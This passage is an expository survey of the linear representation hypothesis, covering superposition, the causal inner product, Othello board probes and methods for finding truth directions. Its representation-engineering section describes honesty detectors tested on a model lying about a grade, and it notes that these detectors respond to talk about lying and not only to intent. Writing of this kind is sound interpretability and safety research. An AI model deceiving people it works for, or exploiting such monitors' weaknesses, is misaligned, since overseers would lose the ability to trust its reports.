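Elhage and colleagues argue for linearity mainly on the grounds that a typical layer starts by taking weighted sums of its input. A neuron can therefore pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, while a feature stored in another form would take several layers to extract. What the network learns about a direction also carries over to every input in which that direction occurs. They offer this as an intuition about efficiency, not as a proof that trained networks must work this way.

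A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more than *d* features, which they called superposition. One of their small networks had two dimensions for five artificial features. When the features were common, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because each feature that is present also looks like a faint trace of several others. This interference can affect probes too. Elhage and colleagues warn that an activation may resemble known examples of deception only because an unrelated feature has a similar direction.

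"Toy Models of Superposition" does not settle what a feature is. Its working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and the paper concedes that this is slightly circular.

### Strong and weak forms

The claim that networks represent features as directions has a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, and a weak form, in which some are. Smith (2024) drew this distinction in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form "much more speculative", since finding many directions doesn't show that every feature is one.

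One clear counterexample would refute the strong form. No counterexample can refute the weak form, as Lee and colleagues point out, because its defenders can always reply that a failed case wasn't one of the "some". Finding a direction for gender in one model is also poor evidence that another model has a direction for honesty, and new models keep replacing the ones that researchers have studied. Lee and colleagues do cite some evidence about which features are likely to be linear. Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map captures relations such as country and capital, whose members often occur together in the training data, but not rarer pairings such as company and chief executive.

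Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with specific claims, each about the formation or use of one feature in one layer of one model, on one dataset. A formation claim holds if some linear map predicts the feature from the activations with error below a stated threshold, which makes the feature decodable. A use claim holds if a specified intervention on the activations changes the model's output in the corresponding way. In this form the hypothesis can be shown to be false, but it no longer supports conclusions about untested features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, where they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

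### Three claims about one concept

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that researchers were using "linear representation" for three different claims about a concept such as gender:

- Subspace: pairs of words that differ only in gender, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all differ along the same direction.
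- Measurement: a linear probe can predict gender.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the activation changes the gender of the output and leaves other concepts alone.

They then worked out how the claims are related. At its last layer, a language model turns the text so far, *x*, into an activation λ(*x*). It also has an output vector γ(*y*) for each word *y* in its vocabulary. The probability that *y* comes next is proportional to exp(λ(*x*)ᵀγ(*y*)), so the ratio between the probabilities of two words depends only on the difference between their output vectors:

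log [P(queen | *x*) / P(king | *x*)] = λ(*x*)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the numbers in λ(*x*), so it is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between two output vectors. If the subspace claim is true, the differences for all male-female pairs point in the same direction, and that one direction predicts gender for every pair. Park and colleagues derive the measurement claim from the subspace claim in this way.

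They add that this direction has one advantage over a trained probe. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe trained to detect French could learn to rely partly on gender. That correlation would not affect the difference between output vectors.

### The causal inner product

The intervention claim is harder to derive, because the best direction for reading a concept is generally not the best one for changing it. To convert one direction into the other, Park and colleagues need an inner product, a rule that assigns a number to any two vectors and so defines lengths and angles. The ordinary inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Two vectors are perpendicular if their inner product is zero.

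Training doesn't determine that the ordinary dot product is the right way to measure angles. If we doubled the first entry of every output vector and halved the first entry of every last-layer activation, every product λ(*x*)ᵀγ(*y*) would stay the same, and so would the model's predictions. But the perpendicular output-space vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are only 53 degrees apart. The angle between two concept directions is therefore meaningful only once someone has justified a choice of inner product.

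Park and colleagues base their choice on which concepts can vary independently. Gender and language can, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A switch from English to French and a switch from English to Russian can't, because a word cannot make both. A causal inner product is one under which any two independently variable concepts are perpendicular. Park and colleagues assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, and derive a whole family of candidates. They have no principle for choosing among these, so they use the simplest:

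⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ *v*

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. It measures how widely the vocabulary spreads in each direction, and its inverse gives less weight to directions in which words vary a lot.

A vocabulary of four words in two dimensions shows the effect. The output vectors are (−2, 0) for "king", (0, 1) for "queen", (0, −1) for "roi" and (2, 0) for "reine". Changing male to female adds (2, 1) in both languages, and changing English to French adds (2, −1) for both genders. The first entries have a variance of 2 and the second entries a variance of 0.5, with no correlation, so the inverse covariance multiplies first entries by 0.5 and second entries by 2. The causal inner product of the two concept directions is 0.5 × 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 × (−1) = 0, so they are perpendicular, as they should be.

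The vector for changing gender is the inverse covariance times (2, 1), which is (1, 2). Adding a vector to the activation raises or lowers each word's score, the exponent in the probability formula:

| Word | Change after adding (2, 1) | Change after adding (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| king | −4 | −2 |
| queen | +1 | +2 |
| roi | −1 | −2 |
| reine | +4 | +2 |

Both vectors raise the score of "queen" relative to "king". But (2, 1), the ideal direction for reading gender, also raises "roi" relative to "king" by three points, so it pushes the model towards French. The vector (1, 2) changes only gender, leaving the balance between "roi" and "king" and between "reine" and "queen" unchanged.

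Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. A change of coordinates in the activation space transforms the two differently, and matching one to the other requires choosing an inner product. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one need not support another.

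### Tests on LLaMA-2 and the limit to the last layer

Park and colleagues tested their account on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They collected word pairs for 27 concepts, including gender, plural nouns, verb forms and translation between languages. For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from all the other pairs and checked whether the held-out pair pointed the same way. Held-out pairs matched the direction much more closely than random word pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. The French-to-Spanish direction, estimated from single words, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not.

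To test the intervention claim, Park and colleagues used prompts such as "Long live the", for which the model's most probable next word was "king". As they added more of the gender vector, "queen" became the most probable word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they added the vector at the last layer, where only the output formula remains to be applied. Since they built the vector from the output vectors, adding it is almost bound to shift the balance between those words. The experiment is a better test of whether other concepts stay unchanged, and they mostly do in the plotted examples.

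Most of the 27 concept directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, and the exceptions were mostly between related concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that this pattern appears "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". Random directions in such a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and Lee and colleagues add that rescaling by the inverse covariance can produce the same effect for random vectors. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore poor evidence that the inner product captures anything about meaning. The held-out word pairs are better evidence because random pairs failed that test.

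The proof applies only to the last layer because it starts from the formula for the next word's probability, in which the log-ratio of two probabilities is exactly a weighted sum of the last-layer activation's entries. An activation in the middle of the network passes through further layers, with attention and other non-linear steps, before it affects the output. The log-ratio is then no longer a weighted sum of its entries, and the output vectors no longer show which direction represents which concept. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers. Later theory covers other kinds of concept but still applies only to the last layer. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) covers concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal".

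Yet linear methods usually work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a comparison of six concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, in which probing and steering were most effective at layer 15 of 28. The structural probe also did best in BERT's middle layers. Nobody has explained why linear structure should be clearest in layers the theory doesn't cover, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. They do show that in any layer, adding a vector *v* with strength α raises the reading along *v* by α‖*v*‖², but this doesn't establish whether the model's output changes.

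### Circles and concentric codes

Several studies have found features that are not single directions. Lee and colleagues list work by Engels and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A line that kept the days in order would put two neighbouring days, such as Sunday and Monday, at opposite ends.

A second counterexample comes from gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks similar to LSTMs. Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs can encode a token's position in a sequence by how far an activation lies from the centre, regardless of its direction. The positions form concentric layers, like those of an onion. Christopher Manning, who developed the structural probe with Hewitt, co-wrote the paper.

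Yao and colleagues reply that the circle can still count as linear, because a linear representation need not be one-dimensional. The circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace just as a line is. A linear probe could name the day using seven weighted sums that each peak at a different point on the circle. A perfect circle of weekdays would therefore satisfy the definition of a formation claim that Lee and colleagues propose, although their table lists it among the non-linear cases. Concentric codes are harder to count as linear, because no straight line separates a small ring from a larger ring around it, and no flat boundary separates concentric spheres in any number of dimensions.

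This reply protects the hypothesis but makes it less definite. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature, and that even non-linear codes can qualify if the features are exotic enough. For example, a model's representation of an Othello board looks more linear under some ways of labeling the pieces than under others. Someone who can choose the features after seeing the results can defend almost any version of the hypothesis.

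### Is the parse tree a linear representation?

Lee and colleagues leave Hewitt and Manning's 2019 study out of their survey because, they argue, its linearity was a restriction meant to stop the probe from learning to parse, not a hypothesis about the model. They grant that studies of this kind inspired later work. But Hewitt and Manning also preferred a linear map because it tests a stricter claim about the distances between all pairs of words. That claim is about the model's geometry, so one can compare it with the linear representation hypothesis whatever their motives were.

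The structural probe finds a subspace and a way to measure distance within it, but not the kind of direction the hypothesis describes, such as one for "subject" or "verb". Rotating the mapped space would leave every predicted distance unchanged, so the rows of the matrix *B* have no meaning on their own. The probe also predicts distances between pairs of words, whereas a feature in Elhage and colleagues' sense is a property of a single activation.

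The predictions aren't linear in the activations either, because the probe squares the result of its linear map. This matters most for the depth probe, which predicts a word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its mapped vector. The mapped vectors of equally deep words should therefore lie on a sphere around the origin, with deeper words on larger spheres. This concentric arrangement is similar to the one in GRUs that counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. The probe's success doesn't rule out a direction that also tracks depth. Settling this would require comparing the depth probe directly with an ordinary linear probe.

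Two later ideas bring parse trees closer to the hypothesis. Reif and colleagues' sum of edge vectors has the same form as Elhage and colleagues' sum of features, with every *x*ᵢ equal to 0 or 1. However, the edge vectors can change from sentence to sentence, whereas a feature's direction must mean the same thing across inputs. The label directions in Diego-Simón and colleagues' polar probe meet that requirement. After the probe's map is applied, the vector from a verb to its subject is roughly the same in every sentence, just as the vector from "king" to "queen" resembles the one from "man" to "woman". This is close to Park and colleagues' subspace claim, but it concerns grammatical relations between words in a sentence rather than contrasts between words in a vocabulary.

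Like the causal inner product, the structural probe replaces the ordinary inner product with another one. Yao and colleagues observe that none of the usual versions of the hypothesis needs an inner product, and that researchers introduce one through their evidence, such as the cosine of the angle between two directions. Hewitt and Manning's claim does need one, because it is about distances. They trained the matrix *A* = *B*ᵀ*B* to supply a better inner product than the ordinary one. If someone changed the coordinates of the activations with an invertible matrix *C*, replacing *B* with *BC*⁻¹ would restore every predicted distance, so the claim doesn't depend on the original coordinates.

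Hewitt and Manning fitted their inner product to parse trees, and it gives no weight to any direction that *B* maps to zero. Park and colleagues calculated theirs from the vocabulary's output vectors, without labels, and it gives some weight to every direction. They cite Hewitt and Manning among earlier studies of the geometry of representations, and describe their own work as "largely orthogonal" to these.

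### Words in roles

A plain sum of concept vectors has trouble with grammar because addition ignores order. "The cat chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the cat" have the same words and roles, so adding the vectors for "cat", "mouse", "subject" and "object" gives the same total for both. Elhage and colleagues mention but set aside a version of this problem in a footnote, in which a network that represents a red triangle and a blue square has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape.

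Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, take up an older answer, the tensor product representation. It has a vector *f* for each filler, such as a word, and a vector *r* for each role, such as subject. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every entry of *f* by every entry of *r*, which gives a table of numbers written *f* ⊗ *r*. The representation of the sentence is the sum of these tables. Take (1, 0) for "cat" and for the subject role, and (0, 1) for "mouse" and for the object role. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

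- cat as subject, mouse as object: rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)
- mouse as subject, cat as object: rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)

The tables differ, so word order is no longer lost. Multiplying a table by the subject vector returns its first column, which is the vector for "cat" in the first table and for "mouse" in the second. This step, called unbinding, is a linear map. If models store sentences this way, a linear probe for the subject should succeed, because it can do the unbinding.

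Zhang and McCoy tested the idea by training an encoder to imitate a network's activations from a list of fillers and roles. They began with small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. On average, the encoder explained about 94% of the variation in the activations. When they replaced the real activation with the encoder's output, the network still produced the correct sequence 99.97% of the time. They then tested sentences such as "The actor will see the chef", taking language models' activations at the final full stop. The encoder explained over 90% of the variation in three models designed to produce sentence vectors, and over 60% in three language models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

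Role binding is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. Each bound pair, such as "cat as subject", is still a fixed direction, and the sentence is a sum of these directions. The tensor product adds a rule for building them, so that "cat as subject" and "cat as object" are both built from "cat". A model without that rule would need an unrelated direction for each word in each role. Zhang and McCoy think this is implausible for ordinary language because there would be far too many combinations.

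However, their fits don't establish the rule. An encoder with a separate vector for every word in every role could match the training activations at least as well, because it would be less constrained. All the sentences also had the same form, and Zhang and McCoy supplied the roles themselves. A harder test would be to train the encoder on some words only as subjects and then check whether it predicts their activations as objects.

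Zhang and McCoy used tensor products to look for a whole sentence inside one activation, with its roles already known. The structural probe instead compares the activations of different words. It identifies which words are linked but not their roles, which only the polar probe's labels supply.

### Three senses of "precursor"

Calling syntax probing a precursor of the linear representation hypothesis could mean that the hypothesis derives from probing, that probing anticipated it, or that two groups of researchers found similar things independently. The difference affects how strong the combined evidence is, because independent findings support each other, while a later study that borrows an earlier one's method may also repeat its mistakes.

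The evidence that the linear representation hypothesis derives from the parse-tree result is weak. Elhage and colleagues list the results that led them to think of features as directions. The list includes word analogies, similar arithmetic in image generators, and neurons that respond to recognisable properties, but not parse trees. Barez and colleagues describe language and vision researchers as separate communities that often asked related questions and only later came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability". The polar probe does derive from Hewitt and Manning's work, but it refines syntax probing and is not a source of the general hypothesis.

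Syntax probing has a better claim to have anticipated the linear representation hypothesis than to have influenced it. By 2019 Hewitt and Manning had shown that a linear map into a small subspace can recover a complex structure that nobody had labelled for the model. This anticipates the measurement claim, especially in its multi-dimensional form, but not the intervention claim, because Hewitt and Manning changed no activations. They also didn't propose one direction per concept. Linzen and colleagues came closer to that in 2016 with their axis for singular and plural nouns, and Mikolov and colleagues did so even earlier.

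Independent discovery is the hardest of the three to establish. Reif and colleagues' work on trees and Elhage and colleagues' theory of superposition both rely on the fact that high-dimensional spaces contain many nearly perpendicular directions, but Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both papers and may have brought the idea from one to the other. The two inner products are a better candidate for independent discovery. Park and colleagues knew of the structural probe, but they reached their own formula by a different argument and from different data.

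## Decoding experiments beyond syntax: reading board states, truth and honesty

By 2022 researchers were also using probes to look for information other than grammar, such as the position in a board game or whether a statement is true. Board positions are easier to test because the rules determine what is on every square, whereas the correct parse tree depends on the annotation scheme. Truth and honesty matter more in practice but are harder to study, since there is no agreed way to label what a model "believes".

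### Othello: a model trained only on moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move flips every opposing disc that lies in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and each move must flip at least one. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of past moves does not directly show which moves are now legal.

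Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT model on the move lists of 20 million random legal games of Othello. The model had one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place discs, but it was not given the rules or told which squares are neighbours. After training, its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, they trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. On sequences it had not seen, this copy predicted illegal moves in 0.02% of cases.

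Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activation for the latest move. A linear probe was wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than its 26.7% error on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7%. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong on about 25% of squares, so the probe's extra flexibility alone does not explain the result. They concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

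They also changed the activations to test whether the representation affects the model's moves. They used gradient descent to adjust an activation until the probe decoded a different disc on one square, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions mostly matched those moves, even when no legal game could have produced the board.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

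A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same model with different labels. It labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" or "white". A linear probe now recovered the board almost perfectly.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, first layer | Accuracy, best layer |
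|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The colour of the disc, *c*, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

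*c* = *m* × *t*

Suppose the model stores *m* and *t* along two directions. A linear probe for colour can only compute a weighted sum, *am* + *bt* + *d*. Its outputs for the two black cases, (*m*, *t*) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2*d*, and so do its outputs for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No cutoff can therefore put both black cases on one side and both white cases on the other. A probe with a hidden layer can separate the colours because it can compute the product *mt*.

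The same reasoning explains the 75% in the table. According to Li and colleagues, about 53% of squares are empty, and whether a square is empty depends only on whether someone has played there, which a linear probe can detect. A probe that identified all the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%.

Both sets of results are therefore correct and describe the same activations. The board's representation looked linear or non-linear depending on which of two equivalent descriptions the researchers chose. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, since black and white seem the obvious labels to a person watching the game. They also imagine a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears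 in Newton's law of gravity. The structural probe's squared distances raise the same issue.

Nanda and colleagues chose their labels after the earlier ones had failed, so they needed evidence beyond the score. They took the probe's direction for a label, *v*, and added a multiple of it to the activation at every layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, for example, they added the "mine" direction for that square. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors in predicting legal moves, counting both wrong inclusions and omissions, fell from 2.72 to 0.10. The gradient method of Li and colleagues, which needs several steps of optimisation, left an average of 0.12 errors. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02. These results support the "mine" and "yours" labels much better than probe accuracy alone, because we would not expect an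 arbitrary relabelling to control the moves.

The model does not seem to derive every move from a completed board, however. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Editing the board in these late positions still changed the moves as expected, so the model may use more than one method at once.

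One of their baselines also looks too weak. They list accuracies of 34–37% for a linear probe on an untrained network, but always answering "empty" would score about 53%. Li and colleagues' untrained network gave 71–73% with black and white labels, which is a more demanding baseline, but 99.6% is still far higher.

Later Othello studies broadly support the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies, from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last, and finds that the linear probe also succeeds on a model with a single layer. One layer has little room to work out a long series of flips, so part of the high score may come from discs that were never flipped, which belong to the player about to move if that player placed them. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models,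 including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report matching the models' features to the board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, and the features were very similar across models. If a method without labels finds the same board, the researcher's choice of labels is less of a concern.

### Four ways to find a concept direction

In Othello, every square has a correct label. To find a truth direction in a language model, researchers instead collect statements they know to be true or false, and usually save the activation at each statement's last token. They can turn these activations into a direction in several ways.

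Logistic regression is the linear probe for a property with two values. It estimates the probability that a statement with activation *h* is true as

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w*·*h* is the weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets *w* and *b* to maximize the probability of the correct labels. The direction is *w*, which is perpendicular to the boundary between statements classified as true and those classified as false.

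The difference of class means needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones:

*v* = μ(true) − μ(false)

Suppose activations had only two numbers and a researcher had three statements, each in a false and a true version.

| Statement | False version | True version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| 3 | (5, 5) | (8, 5) |

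The false versions average (2, 2) and the true ones (5, 2), so *v* = (3, 0). A statement's score is therefore 3 times its first number, and it counts as true if that score is above 10.5, the score of the point halfway between the two averages. The false versions score 0, 3 and 15, and the true versions score 9, 12 and 24. The false version scoring 15 and the true version scoring 9 are misclassified, because the first number also depends on differences between the statements that are unrelated to truth.

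Logistic regression would find the direction (1, −1). Subtracting the second number from the first removes the irrelevant variation, so every false version scores 0 and every true version scores 3. But adding (3, 0) to a false version gives exactly its true counterpart, while a step along (1, −1) also changes the second number, which should stay the same. The direction that classifies best here therefore differs from the one along which truth varies, as in Park and colleagues' account of reading and changing gender. The two would be the same if the irrelevant variation were equally large in every direction.

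Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, does without labels of true and false. For each question, the researcher writes one version that ends in "yes" and another that ends in "no". A linear probe followed by σ assigns them the probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and training minimises

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

Exactly one of the two answers is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, and the first term penalises any departure from that. A probe could satisfy this term by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertainty. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "no" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect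 the final word. However, the formula doesn't refer to truth, so any other property that holds for exactly one answer in each pair would fit it equally well. The method also doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true".

The fourth method applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences between paired activations. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In the example, all three differences between the true and false versions are (3, 0). PCA normally subtracts the average first, which would reduce them all to zero. Flipping the sign of alternate differences avoids this. The differences become (−3, 0), (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which vary only along the first number, so PCA returns the direction (1, 0). Like CCS, the method doesn't determine which end of the direction is true and which is false.

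### Reading honesty: representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) read concepts mainly with PCA on paired differences, a procedure they call Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), after brain scans. For a concept such as truthfulness, they use a template to ask the model how much of the concept each text contains, and save the activation of the template's last token. The first principal component of the differences between pairs of these activations is the "reading vector" *v*. A new text with activation *h* gets the score *h*·*v*. Between 5 and 128 example texts are typically enough to find *v*.

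For honesty, which they treat as something a model does, they give the model the same text under two instructions, one to be honest and the other to be dishonest. They save the activations at every token of the response, and the inputs to PCA are

(−1)ⁱ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻)

where *h*ᵢ⁺ comes from the honest version of example *i* and *h*ᵢ⁻ from the dishonest one.

Zou and colleagues describe the method as unsupervised because PCA uses no labels, but they use some labelled examples to choose the layer and the sign of the direction. Accuracy also fell sharply when they gave the model the texts without the template, so a reading depends on the researcher's prompt as well as on the model and the probe.

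The honesty vector distinguished held-out examples with the two instructions more than 90% of the time. It may detect honesty, or only whether the prompt asked for a lie, since either would explain this result. Zou and colleagues therefore also tried situations that gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to. In one, a student who had received a D− could claim a better grade. Their detector, which adds up scores from twenty middle layers, responded more strongly when the model lied, but it also responded when the model merely discussed lying, as in the phrase "say that I did better". A similar detector for immorality reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Zou and colleagues concede that it may not reliably track intent.

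Zou and colleagues tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. LLaMA-2-Chat-70B chose the correct answer 29.9% of the time when they scored each answer by the probability the model gave it. The reading vector chose correctly up to 69.8% of the time. They attribute much of this gap to dishonesty because, in their view, the model has an internal concept of truth and knowingly departs from it.

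That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The result shows that correct answers are decodable, but the direction might track something other than truth, such as the phrasing typical of reliable sources. Much of the gain doesn't require access to activations. When Zou and colleagues asked the 70B model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, accuracy reached 59.2%, and for the 13B model this method was about as good as the reading vector (50.3%, against 49.6–54.2%). Scoring answers by their probability may be a poor way to elicit true answers from the model.

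Zou and colleagues recognise that prediction alone shows only a correlation, and they propose four kinds of experiment:

- Correlation: does the direction predict the concept, on new data of the same kind and of other kinds?
- Manipulation: does strengthening or suppressing activity along the direction change the model's behaviour?
- Termination: does performance fall when the researcher removes the direction from the activations?
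- Recovery: if the researcher removes the concept completely and then restores only this direction, does performance return?

They compare termination to lesion studies in neuroscience and recovery to rescue experiments in genetics. Termination tests whether the direction is necessary, and recovery tests whether it is sufficient.

Most of Zou and colleagues' own experiments test correlation and manipulation. Their fullest comparison also tested termination, using the concept of utility, meaning how pleasant a described situation is. Logistic regression classified situations most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing its direction barely changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best across the three tests, and PCA also did well in all of them. For the manipulation test, they scored the model's continuations with a separate sentiment model, so the results may partly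 reflect how cheerful the text sounded.

A test on memorised quotations has a better control. LLaMA-2-13B completed 89.3% of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a direction for memorised text, derived from literary openings, reduced this to 37.9%, while subtracting a shuffled copy of the direction left it at 87.4%. The model's accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. The direction affected the recall of exact wording much more than factual knowledge.

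Other groups have since decoded many more properties with linear methods. Lee and colleagues list the latitude and longitude of places in LLaMA-2 and Pythia, political perspective in three 7-billion-parameter models, and truthfulness and honesty in LLaMA-2 models of three sizes. Accuracy on such datasets doesn't show how well probes for deception work in deployed systems.

### What carried over from the structural probe

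Researchers find the concept directions with the same basic design as Hewitt and Manning's probe. They freeze a language model, choose a layer, and linearly map its activations to far fewer dimensions. The methods differ in what the map predicts, how much data it needs, and how researchers use it afterwards.

| | Structural probe | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | a distance for every pair of words | one score for a token or text |
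| Dimensions kept | 64 to 128 are enough | one |
| Training material | a treebank parsed by hand | as few as 5 to 128 texts for LAT |
| Use for steering | none | the researcher adds the same vector to the activations |

Steering is the largest change, and it had no simple equivalent for the structural probe. The probe predicts the distance between two words from the difference between their activations, so adding the same vector to every word's activation would leave every predicted distance unchanged. Changing the tree would require moving different words' activations in different directions. A concept direction instead scores each activation separately, so adding a multiple of that direction to every activation raises every score by the same amount.

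Activations in LLaMA-2-13B have 5,120 dimensions, so with only 128 examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Means and principal components are less flexible, which may partly explain why they work with so little data. The structural probe was constrained in a different way, because its single matrix had to fit the distances between all pairs of words in thousands of sentences.

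The newer work differed partly in its purpose. Hewitt and Manning wanted to know whether a model had learned a structure that linguists had already described. Zou and colleagues wanted to monitor and control models. A direction is useful for that if it works on new inputs, even if nobody can explain what it represents. But a monitor for dishonesty has to respond to dishonesty and not to words that often accompany it, so its users, like Hewitt and Manning, need to know what the model has learned.

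### Two research communities

Similar methods do not prove that later work drew on earlier work, so it also matters whether the researchers read each other. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups that studied the same models with little contact. The older group grew out of natural language processing (NLP) and published at the BlackboxNLP workshop and at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which added a track for interpretability in 2020. The newer group adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability", which Chris Olah coined in 2020 for work on image models at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification.

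This second group turned to language models in 2021, when others had already been working in the field for five years. Many of its members came from outside NLP and hoped that understanding language models would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, where NLP researchers often did not see it. Popular introductions to the newer field often began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, so newcomers were unlikely to encounter the parse-tree studies of 2019.

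Saphra and Wiegreffe collect several complaints from NLP researchers that newer work repeats or overlooks earlier probing research. In 2023 Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". The same year, Belinkov called *Representation Engineering*, by Zou and colleagues, important work but objected that it failed to engage with about five years of research on the same topics. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the neglected research included direct precedents and improved baselines. They quote no reply from Zou and colleagues.

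The paper's references partly support Belinkov. Zou and colleagues cite his review of probing and Alain and Bengio's linear classifier probes. They also credit Elazar and colleagues with showing that removing a probe's direction can reduce performance on a task, which is close to their own termination test. But they give this work only a few sentences, and they do not cite the structural probe or the studies of subject-verb agreement by Linzen, Giulianelli, Hupkes and their colleagues, although the reference list may have changed since Belinkov commented. The omission is more surprising because Zou and colleagues explicitly distinguish their approach from the study of circuits. Their method reads concepts from whole activations, which makes it closer to probing than to most of the mechanistic work with which Saphra and Wiegreffe group it.

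The division was never complete, either. Neel Nanda, whom Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as a leading mechanistic researcher, co-wrote the Othello paper that introduced "mine" and "yours". That paper cites Conneau, Giulianelli and Belinkov, and its appendix discusses the standard criticism that a probe may find information the model doesn't use. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) note that probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability and that many researchers now count it as a mechanistic method. They also think the clash led to a productive exchange between the groups, but their account relies on Saphra and Wiegreffe's, so it is not independent evidence.

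### Rival ancestors

Modern interpretability methods have at least three possible precursors besides syntax probing, and Zou and colleagues cite all of them. One is the word-vector analogies of 2013. Subtracting the activation for "be dishonest" from the activation for "be honest" resembles subtracting "man" from "woman", and Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of vector analogies in later steering methods. Another is Alain and Bengio's linear probe for image classifiers, the source of the frozen network and the linear readout.

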